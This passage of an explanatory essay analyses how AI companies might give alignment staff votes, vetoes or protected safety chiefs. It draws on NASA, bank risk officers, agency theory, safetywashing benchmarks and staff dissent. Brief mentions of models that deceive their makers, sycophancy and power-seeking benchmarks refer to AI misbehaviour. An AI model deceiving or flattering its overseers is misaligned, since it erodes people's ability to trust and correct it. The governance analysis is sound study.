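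$$\frac{aw}{aw+b}=\frac{200w}{200w+1800}=\frac{w}{w+9}$$

To block a two-thirds vote they need more than a third of the total, so $w$ must be greater than 4.5. To win a majority without help they need $w$ to be greater than 9. For any share $\theta$ that they want to exceed, the rule is

$$w>\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\frac{b}{a}$$

These figures assume that all 200 vote the same way. If 40 of them side with everyone else, the remaining 160 need more than 6.4 votes each to block the proposal and more than 15 to win a majority. Alignment researchers often disagree about which dangers matter, so a weight of 4.6 votes each would rarely let them block a proposal.

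Fixed weights also give alignment staff a smaller share of the vote as the rest of the company grows. If the company hires another 1,000 people and none of them work on alignment, the thresholds rise to 7 and 14. Managers could unintentionally weaken the alignment vote by expanding the sales team.

The weights would have to be far larger if outside investors voted too. If alignment staff owned 2 percent of the shares, each of their shares would need more than 24.5 votes to block a two-thirds decision and more than 49 to win a majority. Few investors would buy shares on those terms.

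A separate vote for the alignment class avoids this problem. Under the charter, a proposal would pass only if most of the class also agreed. In a class of 200, any 100 people could then block a proposal, because the other 100 would not be a majority. Hiring outside the class would not change that number. About 5 percent of the staff could stop something that everyone else in the company wanted.

### Who belongs to the class

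Managers could still control the class by changing its membership. If they transfer 201 loyal employees into alignment jobs, the class grows from 200 to 401 members, and the newcomers have a majority that can give the class's consent to anything. If 60 of the original members already agree with the managers, 81 transfers are enough. Managers could also move critics out. After 100 critics leave, 101 newcomers are enough for a majority.

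A higher threshold makes a takeover harder. If consent requires two-thirds of the class, managers with no support among its 200 original members would need to transfer in 400 allies. But in the original class, 67 members could block a proposal, so a small faction might hold up decisions that most alignment staff considered safe.

A company can't solve the problem by banning transfers, because it may have good reasons for them. When Anthropic moved more than 100 people from capability work to alignment and other safety work in November 2026, it was adding to its safety effort. In a class of 200, such newcomers would have become a third of the voters. Several rules could keep the class open to them without letting managers take it over:

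- The charter defines alignment work, and an auditor who reports to independent directors checks what members have actually done over the past year. A new job title is not enough.
- New members wait a year before voting. The number of voting members can grow by at most 20 percent a year, so 200 voters become 240, then 288, then about 345. Newcomers can't outnumber the original 200 until the fourth year.
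- Members whom managers transfer out or dismiss without serious cause keep their votes for a year.
- The list of voters for each decision closes before managers propose it, which prevents last-minute transfers.
- Ballots are secret, since the same managers decide members' pay and promotion.
- Members can't sell their voting shares, and the shares pay no dividends. The company takes them back when a member's right to vote ends.
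- If the class falls below 100 people, its power passes to a committee of independent directors. Otherwise a company could remove the veto by closing the alignment team, as OpenAI closed Superalignment.
- The class must approve any change to these rules.

A drawback of the growth limit is that a company that doubled its alignment staff in a year would leave most of the new people without a vote, even if they were better researchers than the existing staff. The company could loosen the limit when independent directors confirmed that an expansion was genuine.

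The members should not choose their own successors either. A group that could exclude anyone who disagreed with it might stop testing its ideas. It might also use its power to advance its members' careers and favourite projects.

### Consent to named decisions

Shareholders never vote on most decisions that affect alignment. Executives set compute budgets and approve launches, so a shareholder veto over charter changes would not cover those decisions. A right of consent would cover them, because the company would promise not to take certain listed decisions unless the alignment staff agreed.

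The company could put the right in its charter so that an executive can't withdraw it. Since August 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to agree by contract with shareholders that it will seek approval before taking particular actions. Alignment staff who held even one share each could be parties to such a contract and ask a court to enforce it.

NASA tried something similar after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that the shuttle programme funded the NASA safety staff who were supposed to check it. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers, or permission to depart from a technical standard. The authority would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle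 was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

NASA first gave this authority to senior engineers known as warrant holders and paid for their work from a central fund. On matters of human safety they had the same standing as programme managers, and headquarters settled disagreements. But the design depended on the head of the agency, and after about a year a new administrator, Michael Griffin, ended the separate network of warrant holders and moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. The engineers stayed outside the programme managers' chain of command.

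Seven members of the group that checked NASA's response to the accident, including Crippen and Daniel, doubted how much the response had achieved. They warned in *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that the group's separate verdicts on each recommendation might make the whole effort look better than it was.

Two decades later, pressure to fly still shaped NASA's decisions. In 2024 it sent two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, although thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes an independent report, drawing on 66 interviews, that NASA released in February 2026. Some people felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that arguing against the optimists felt like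 "pushing a rock uphill".

The cautious side did win the last argument, and NASA brought the capsule home empty and returned the astronauts in another spacecraft. The report blamed NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's engineering, and a culture determined to have two suppliers. It therefore offers little evidence on whether the engineers had too little formal authority, but it does show that people can have trouble objecting even in an agency that has reorganised twice to make objecting easier.

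An AI company preparing to release a model resembles NASA before a shuttle launch, with managers who want to keep to a schedule and specialists who have doubts. The main difference is that shuttle engineers had detailed written standards, so everyone could tell when a manager needed a waiver, while alignment researchers have few agreed standards. If they had to consent to the release of any "misaligned" model, staff would argue before each release about what "misaligned" meant.

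A right of consent therefore works best when nobody can dispute whether the event that triggers it has happened. Examples are launching a model before a scheduled test has finished, giving alignment less compute than its guaranteed minimum, loosening the safety framework, or letting a new model help train its successor before a waiting period ends. Managers could try to avoid the rule by calling a launch a "research preview", so it should define a launch by what people outside the company can do with the model.

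Holding a vote of 200 people before each of these decisions would be slow, and details would probably leak. Staff could instead elect a committee of seven to decide for them within, say, five working days. But managers who wanted consent would then need to persuade only four people. There would be some protection against this if the committee had to publish its reasons to all the staff who elected it, and they could replace its members.

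German works councils show that staff consent can be routine. Workers may elect one in any workplace with at least five employees, and it shares decisions with managers on matters such as working hours, leave and monitoring. About 40 percent of German workers have one. The councils have no right to decide whether the company should sell a product, and Jäger and colleagues could not measure the councils' effect, so this evidence shows only that requiring staff consent is feasible.

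### A safety chief whom executives cannot dismiss

A company that doesn't want staff elections could instead protect its head of safety, who would report directly to the independent directors and could be dismissed only by them. The head of safety could then deliver bad news about a model without the risk of being fired by executives.

Caputo modeled his proposal on the US Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds. Caputo worried that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive appointed, could disagree with testers who had found a danger and recommend doing nothing. He proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group and the testing team, that members of both be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the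 company's growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and use resources that could have gone into useful products.

A separate budget matters at least as much to an alignment chief as protection from dismissal. A rule that only the board could remove Jan Leike would not have given his team at OpenAI more chips. Executives could also reassign a chief's best people, exclude the chief from meetings, or offer the chief a large payment to resign quietly. Independent directors would therefore need to control the chief's pay, budget and senior staff, and the chief would need a right to see any model or test result.

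The directors must also be independent in practice. If the chief executive chooses them, the head of alignment still answers indirectly to the chief executive.

Banks offer evidence on whether a powerful risk officer reduces risk. Like AI companies, they pay staff well for results that arrive quickly, while the worst losses are rare and come later. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) studied 74 large American bank groups from 2000 to 2008. It scored each bank's risk management on measures such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the directors who oversaw risk had banking experience, and how often those directors met.

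Banks with stronger risk management took less risk the following year. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's risk management score was associated with a large fall in tail risk, of 0.62 standard deviations. Tail risk here means the average loss on the bank's shares during the stock market's worst 5 percent of days. The calculation compared each bank with itself at other times, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks can't explain the result.

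Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) extended the study to 72 banks over 1995–2010, using a slightly different measure of tail risk. They again found less risk at banks with stronger controls. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

The association may not be entirely causal. A bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets at the same time, in which case the officer's power would have had little effect. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result, but they considered the two explanations very difficult to separate.

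Two of their other findings are relevant to AI companies. Banks that had taken heavy losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, so heavy losses did not reliably lead to reform. Shareholders in banks with strong controls earned higher returns during the crisis years but not in normal ones, which suggests that investors may not reward an AI company for having a strong safety chief until something has gone badly wrong.

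The comparison with banks applies only partly. The score measured the risk officer's pay and standing and the quality of the board's oversight, but not who could dismiss the officer, so it supports giving a safety chief high status more directly than it supports protection from dismissal. Banks also have long records of bad loans, while nobody has comparable data on models that deceive their makers. Tail risk here means losses to the bank's own shareholders, but a safety chief at an AI company would also have to protect people who own no shares. The bank data don't show whether a strong risk officer does that.

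### Why owners might refuse

An owner may refuse a laboratory's request for independence, as Google reportedly did with DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

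Google had obvious reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had paid for the laboratory, covered years of losses (£477 million in 2019 alone), and written off a £1.1 billion loan. Independence would have left Google paying for research it could no longer direct, just as that research was becoming important to its products. A veto for alignment staff is a much smaller request than the one DeepMind's founders made, so an owner might accept it. But the founders ran the whole laboratory, which gave them a stronger bargaining position than most alignment teams would have.

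Even a reasonable owner might turn down a narrow veto. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a veto would lower the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys it by half a percentage point. The veto is worth $5 billion a year to the owners, so they should refuse it if it also delays several launches at a total cost of $8 billion. Now suppose the same disaster would do $5 trillion of damage to other people. The veto would save those people an expected $25 billion a year, far more than the delays cost, but the owners would still refuse it because none of that $25 billion would go to them.

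Owners may also fear that staff would use a veto to bargain for other things. The German evidence suggests that giving staff a minority of board seats causes little trouble of this kind, but shareholders could outvote those directors. They couldn't outvote staff who held a veto, so an owner could accept the German findings and still refuse to grant one.

Staff have the most bargaining power when a company badly needs them. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, an AI technologist guesses that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, though the number has since grown. The letter OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 showed what a threat to leave can achieve when nearly everyone joins in. An alignment team has less power on its own, because a company can keep selling its current model after the team leaves. It would need support from capability researchers, whom rivals are eager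 to hire and whose departure would delay the next model.

Founders can most easily give alignment staff votes or vetoes before they have sold much of the company. DeepMind's founders were still negotiating after they had sold their company. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's consent to create a new class of shares that elected directors. Anthropic's founders control most of the general shareholder vote, so they could probably pass a charter amendment if the board proposed one. Investors who bought shares in November 2026 knew that the founders could outvote them, but nobody had told them to expect a veto for alignment staff.

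## Principal-agent problems when safety staff hold power

Alignment staff with a veto would be deciding on other people's behalf, and it isn't obvious whether those people are the company or the public. The company employs them, and their managers can dismiss them. But the veto would be meant to protect the public, which did not choose them and cannot remove them. They would also be hard to supervise, because they know more about a model's faults than almost anyone who might check their judgement.

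### Who acts for whom

Each group with power over a model at OpenAI or Anthropic formally serves someone, but often not the people who can remove it.

| Group | Whom it should serve | Who can hold it to that | What may pull it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's trustees | A purpose: responsible AI for humanity's benefit | Fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends; the company and large stockholders, in court | Good relations with the company |
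| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The charity's mission | The attorneys general | The Foundation's stake and, for most of them, a seat on the company's board |
| Company directors | Stockholders, people the company affects and the public benefit (at OpenAI, only the mission on safety questions) | At Anthropic, the Trust, the founders and other shareholders; at OpenAI, mainly the Foundation | The share price and ties to the chief executive |
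| Chief executives | The company | The board | Rivals' speed and the need to raise money |
| Alignment staff | The company, as managers direct | Their managers | Shares, careers and favourite research |

The table omits investors because they act for themselves, and the public because it makes no decisions. As Anthropic's general counsel told TIME, the public benefit corporation form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and the public cannot sue over how directors use that flexibility.

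Anthropic created its Trust partly to fill this gap, but someone also has to watch the trustees. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The company can sue the trustees, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but presumably not trustees who allow a profitable, unsafe plan.

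A company that gave alignment staff a veto would have to decide who could remove the veto holders. If executives could remove them, the veto would depend on the executives' goodwill. If the alignment staff elected them, the veto holders would answer to colleagues whose budgets and careers depend on how seriously the company takes danger. If nobody could remove them, the public would have to trust their judgment of what serves the public interest.

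### What the right to decide is worth

In many organisations, the person with the right to decide mostly approves what better-informed people propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how much control such a person really has.

In their model, an overseer and a manager can choose one of several plans, which look alike until someone investigates. Some plans would do real damage, so neither person would pick one blindly. The overseer learns what each plan would do with probability $E$, and the manager learns it with probability $e$. An informed overseer picks the plan she prefers. If only the manager is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. When overseers have formal authority, the outcomes therefore divide like this:

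$$\text{overseers choose: } E \qquad \text{managers choose: } (1-E)\,e \qquad \text{default: } (1-E)(1-e)$$

Suppose overseers hold every formal decision right but learn the facts in 20 percent of cases, while managers independently learn them in 80 percent. Overseers then decide 20 percent of cases. Managers decide the 64 percent where only they know the facts, more than three times as many. In the remaining 16 percent nobody is informed and the default applies.

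The table compares this with giving managers the formal authority, and with giving overseers better information.

| Arrangement | Overseers choose | Managers choose | Default applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers have formal authority | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Overseers have formal authority | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Overseers have formal authority and learn the facts 40% of the time | 40% | 48% | 12% |

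Giving overseers formal authority changes who decides only when both sides know the facts ($E \times e$), which is 16 percent of cases. The default settles another 16 percent. If overseers find out twice as much for themselves, they decide an additional 20 percent of all cases. In this example, independent information and the choice of default each matter at least as much as formal authority.

When both sides know less, the default matters far more. If overseers learn the facts 10 percent of the time and managers 50 percent, formal authority makes a difference in 5 percent of cases and the default determines the outcome in 45 percent. Decisions about a new model whose abilities nobody has fully tested may be closer to this example. Aghion and Tirole assume that the default is to do nothing, but an AI company's default may be to launch on the planned date.

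$E$ includes only what overseers can learn without relying on managers. Directors who read only the chief executive's reports have an $E$ close to zero. They can still use their formal authority to refuse every plan until managers prove that it isn't harmful. This works for evidence the directors can verify, such as logs of tests that another engineer can rerun, but not for a manager's assurance.

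Real authority does less harm when the person who has it wants what the overseers want. If $\alpha$ is how good the managers' favourite plan is for the overseers, compared with the overseers' own favourite, overseers can expect this fraction of the best possible result:

$$E+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha$$

With the original 20 and 80 percent, and $\alpha$ at one half, the result is 52 percent. Doubling the overseers' own information raises it to 64 percent. If people whose aims fit the overseers' much better ($\alpha$ at 0.9) prepared the proposals instead, it would rise from 52 to 78 percent. This favours having alignment staff prepare the case for or against a launch, provided they share the overseers' aims.

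The model also supports letting alignment staff decide some matters outright, because people investigate less when they expect a superior to overrule them. A researcher who knows that the launch will go ahead anyway has little reason to spend a month looking for faults. A binding veto would make that month worthwhile, but the overseers would have to accept some decisions they dislike.

Someone who expects to be overruled may also keep quiet. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping the overseer investigate only if the value to him of the overseer's favourite plan, as a fraction of the value of his own favourite, exceeds his chance of learning the facts himself. Managers who learn the facts 80 percent of the time would therefore help only overseers whose choices gave them more than 80 percent of what they wanted, so they may be least willing to inform strict overseers.

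### Shares, appointments and too much caution

Alignment staff with shares in the company lose money when they delay a valuable model. As calculated earlier, a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's share price could cost an employee with average holdings about $1.2 million. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why shares also make employees more willing to take risks. Employees on salary alone have reason to want a stable company because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, but shares let them profit if it succeeds. There is no public evidence on how much owning shares affects alignment researchers' judgements.

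Executives can also influence oversight by choosing the overseers. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected OpenAI's board. A critic it interviewed argues that the directors face no tighter constraints than their predecessors did in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything extreme soon, but thinks a company should design its governance for successors who may be less congenial. Kevin Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing Anthropic's first trustees could help preserve its mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. An executive who knows the field may well choose good overseers, but outsiders can't tell whether the choice was wise or just convenient until the overseers have to refuse something.

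Powerful safety staff could also be too cautious. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected cost of $100 million. A month of extra work would remove the danger but cost the company and its customers $300 million. On those figures, the company should release the model now. But a safety chief who would be blamed for a disaster and lose nothing from a delay would insist on the extra month.

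If the safety chief owned shares, the chief would bear some of the cost of the delay. Taking shares away from safety staff therefore removes a financial motive to avoid necessary delays, but it also makes staff more likely to impose unnecessary ones.

Larger budgets are another temptation. Aghion and Tirole count new skills and the chance to show ability among the private benefits that lead subordinates to recommend the wrong project. If a team gets more chips whenever it reports more danger, it has a reason to describe an ambiguous result in alarming terms, and its managers would have trouble judging whether the alarm was justified. This is a theoretical worry, and no such pattern has been documented among alignment teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team, the best-documented case, had too few chips.

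### Capability work with a safety label

A team can also spend a safety budget on work that mainly makes models more capable. This is easy if the test scores used to measure safety progress rise whenever models improve. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often that happens.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most, a method called principal component analysis. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a capability score. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, a standard test with a published score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are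 identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
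| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly capability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. This would be much harder to do with sycophancy, because it got worse as models became more capable.

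Ren and colleagues warn against guessing which benchmarks track capability. When they compared language models, one common measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another that looks interchangeable with it had a 20.1 percent correlation. They also criticise developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure when the benchmark's creators had included that part to check ordinary question-answering.

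These results show that companies can relabel work, but not how often they do. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers examined scores, not budgets. A project with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. But the company would probably have made that improvement anyway, so it needn't use money reserved for alignment for it. A badly designed test may also show a low correlation while measuring nothing useful.

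Alignment staff, like executives, could exploit the labels. A team whose budget depends on visible progress will be tempted to choose a benchmark on which the next, larger model will score better even without the team's work. An auditor checking a budget reserved for alignment could ask each team whether its measure would have risen without the project, and could test the answer on models of different sizes to which the project's work had not been applied. Projects that fail the test could still go ahead, but with money from the capability budget.

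### Amoral drift and staff who can leave

Even a company with honest accounts and sincere founders may slowly give up its social aims. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017. They considered a listed company that avoids some profitable but harmful activity, and a bidder who offers to buy the shares and start doing it. A shareholder who dislikes the harm may still sell, because one person's shares hardly affect whether the takeover succeeds. If $g$ is the gain from selling, $h$ is what the shareholder would pay to prevent the harm and $\pi$ is the chance that their decision settles the matter, they sell when

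$$g>\pi h$$

A shareholder who would pay $10,000 to prevent the harm, but has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, will sell to a bidder for any gain above one cent. Directors who expect a bid may start the harmful activity themselves to keep control of the company. Hart and Zingales also thought that many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can come to put shareholder value ahead of preventing harm even without a bidder.

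Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons from OpenAI's crisis and added a warning about technologies like AI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. He thought good governance could help for a time, but that governments would have to take responsibility for AI safety.

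*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the main pressure comes from employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but gave these groups shares or profit rights. Unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the business by withdrawing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. In 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave, with Microsoft's support, and defeated directors who had no duty to shareholders.

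On this account, a veto for alignment staff would be weaker than it looks. If they blocked a launch worth billions, capability researchers could threaten to join a rival, and the directors might beg the veto holders to give way. The veto holders could refuse, but they would be unable to train the next model if those researchers left.

Drift is not inevitable, though. Hart and Zingales attribute it to takeover bids and to directors' mistaken belief about their duty. Anthropic's share structure could make an unwanted merger or purchase offer more difficult, according to its prospectus, as reported by UA.News. The mistaken belief should matter less at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. These protections answer Hart and Zingales better than they answer the Harvard chapter, because neither stops employees from leaving.

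Companies owned by charitable foundations are better evidence against drift. They are more common in Europe than in the United States, and research reviewed in the Harvard chapter found them fairly successful commercially. Scholars also credit them with resisting short-term profit motives and keeping to their missions. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors have some distance from the company's managers and feel like owners. OpenAI lacks much of that distance because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which give them little time to feel like owners. It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to companies that need so much outside money and depend on staff whom rivals are eager to hire.

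It is hard to tell whether drift has happened. The Harvard chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 as speculation, and many employees may just have trusted Altman. Critics noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but the critic interviewed by Fortune considers this less important than it looks. Two weeks after selling shares to the public, when drift should have made a delay least likely, Anthropic postponed its next model. But Amodei made that decision, and superstakeholders had little time to react to it.

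### Testing the remedies

Overseers with no shares, such as Anthropic's trustees, are the most obvious remedy, but executives may tell them less. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can ask an AI system for advice instead of the board. In this model, the chief executive has less reason to share information with directors, so companies make their boards less independent to encourage executives to talk to them again. The directors then monitor less, and the chief executive becomes harder to dismiss. Giving the board its own AI system helps but doesn't solve the problem. The result is theoretical and applies to companies in general, but executives at AI companies presumably have the best AI advisers.

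People with no stake may also lack technical knowledge. Critics already say this of Anthropic's trustees. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Those effects matter to the public, but they are a different subject from alignment.

Technical staff who work directly for the trustees or independent directors would help with both problems by raising $E$. They need access to the model and the original test logs, and executives must not control their pay or next contract. One named team should have the job, because Aghion and Tirole show that when several overseers share the benefit of an investigation, each has less reason to investigate.

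Making overseers better informed can backfire, because managers who expect them to intervene may investigate less. Suppose that the managers' chance of learning the facts falls by one percentage point for every point the overseers' chance rises. If the overseers' chance rises from 20 to 40 percent, the managers' chance falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of cases in which nobody knows the facts rises from 16 to 24 percent. Even a company with good investigators therefore needs a default for these cases, which should be to delay the launch until someone has established that the model is safe enough.

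Deferred pay changes employees' incentives rather than their knowledge. A company could promise employees shares that they receive after three years, with more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if there are accidents. Many companies already link executives' pay to social goals in this way, but Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found, in a study the Harvard chapter cites, that executives nearly always reach the targets. Whoever sets and measures the goals would also have great power over employees' pay. The chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's Trust.

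Timing limits deferred pay too. Suppose a company defers $1 million of a researcher's shares for three years, and a hidden fault has a 30 percent chance of being discovered in that time. A researcher who ignores the fault then has an expected loss of only $300,000. More faults would be discovered over ten years, but few researchers would accept that wait when rivals pay sooner. The Harvard chapter concerned dangers that might be decades away. If Christiano is right that a catastrophic loss of control is possible in the very near term, three years is a more useful period, though losing shares would matter little after a catastrophe.

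Companies could also avoid creating superstakeholders by paying in cash. Legal scholars have proposed special loans to raise the money. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would charge low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Both would give shareholders a financial reason to protect the mission. But few lenders would accept such terms, and Anthropic alone has about $900 billion of spending commitments.

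Fixed terms protect overseers from dismissal, but one-year terms, like those of Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's advisory group, leave them dependent on whoever reappoints them. A single nonrenewable term of perhaps five years would remove that dependence and give overseers time to learn the work. It would also keep a poor appointee in place for five years, so independent directors should be able to dismiss an overseer for misconduct or persistent neglect, but not for a single unpopular veto. Staggered terms would stop one chief executive from choosing the whole group at once.

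When executives override a safety recommendation, the company could publish the recommendation and their reasons within a month, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Executives would then have to defend bad reasons in public, but would lose little if their reasons were good. The rule should also cover vetoes by alignment staff, who would state the danger they suspect and the test result that would change their minds, so that others could judge their record.

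That record would be lopsided, because the public may find out when executives override a warning and the model does harm, but can't see how well a safe model would have worked if a veto stopped its release. An independent team could correct some of this by testing a sample of blocked models in a secure environment. Staff may also soften recommendations that will be published, and executives may press for favourable ones so that they never need to override them. The overseers' technical team should therefore be able to see earlier drafts.

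### When alignment staff are wrong

Alignment researchers are unelected, often disagree with one another, and have few agreed standards for calling a model safe. They may also share the same training and assumptions, and so make the same mistakes. These are reasons to question whether 200 of them should be able to deny a useful model to millions of people.

They would probably be wrong often, even if they were good at their jobs. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that alignment staff block 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. They would block 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about 70 percent of their vetoes would be mistakes. If $H$ is the average harm from a dangerous model and $D$ is the average cost of a veto, the vetoes are worth having when

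$$40H>95D, \quad\text{or}\quad H>2.4D$$

The best answer to the objection is to keep $D$ small. If a veto delays a model by a month at a cost of $100 million, the system pays for itself when a dangerous model would do more than about $240 million of harm. If a veto cancels the model and wastes $5 billion, the harm must exceed about $12 billion. A short veto requires much less trust in the people who use it, provided a month is enough to find and repair the fault.

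Alignment staff could have the power to stop a launch for 30 days, during which they must show their evidence to independent directors. Before the period ended, the directors would have to vote on whether the hold was justified, with advice from their own technical staff. If they missed the deadline, the hold should continue until they voted. Otherwise, executives could get the model released by keeping the directors too busy to meet. Shareholders and the public should know when the vote is late.

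Critics can fairly reply that even a month's delay may help a more reckless rival. The directors could consider that argument, but if they accepted it, they would have to do so openly rather than simply keep to the launch date.

This arrangement makes alignment staff answerable to directors, not to the public. Daniel Colson, who runs the nonprofit AI Policy Institute, told TIME that no corporate governance structure is adequate for AI and that governments must issue binding rules. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion after helping to dismiss Altman. They had held about as much formal power over an AI company as any outsiders have, and they wrote that self-regulation becomes unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits.

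## Staff dissent and outside checks

Alignment staff without a vote can still make a decision harder for their company. They can object internally, sign a letter with colleagues, resign, or tell outsiders what they know. They have influence mainly because AI companies compete hard for researchers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that executives worry that staff will conclude they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

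### What it costs to object

An employee who objects in a meeting may lose a manager's goodwill, and perhaps a promotion, but keeps their salary and access to the model. However, managers can ignore the objection without anyone outside the company noticing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not comment.

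A joint letter with many signers lowers the risk to each one, because a company can dismiss three employees much more easily than 300. Disclosing confidential information is the riskiest choice for an employee, who could be fired, be sued, and have trouble finding another job in the industry.

An employee who resigns in protest gives up their salary and any unvested shares. That sacrifice makes their warning more believable, but they can no longer question test results or take part in the company's decisions, and what they know about its models soon goes out of date.

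Resignations also change the mix of views on a team. Suppose that 30 of a team's 100 researchers think the company is moving too fast, and ten of those 30 resign. If 30 percent of their replacements share that view, the team has 23 worried members. If the resignations discourage worried candidates from applying, it may have only 20.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

For a time, OpenAI also made it expensive for employees to criticise it after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or profit rights they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The New York Times valued the equity at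 about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause that allowed this, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. This is one of the clearest cases of dissent changing a company's rules, but OpenAI acted only after press reports based on leaked documents, and the concession did not delay any product.

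In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about involved no illegal act. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.

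OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline is useful only if the people who receive the reports are willing to act on them, so the signers wanted a channel that reached outside the company. Their request about confidential information was harder for any company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

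### The letter and resignations of 2026

In July 2026 staff from several leading AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Because they asked for a joint slowdown, executives could not object that a pause by one company would only help its rivals. But an executive could agree with the letter and then do nothing until everyone else agreed.

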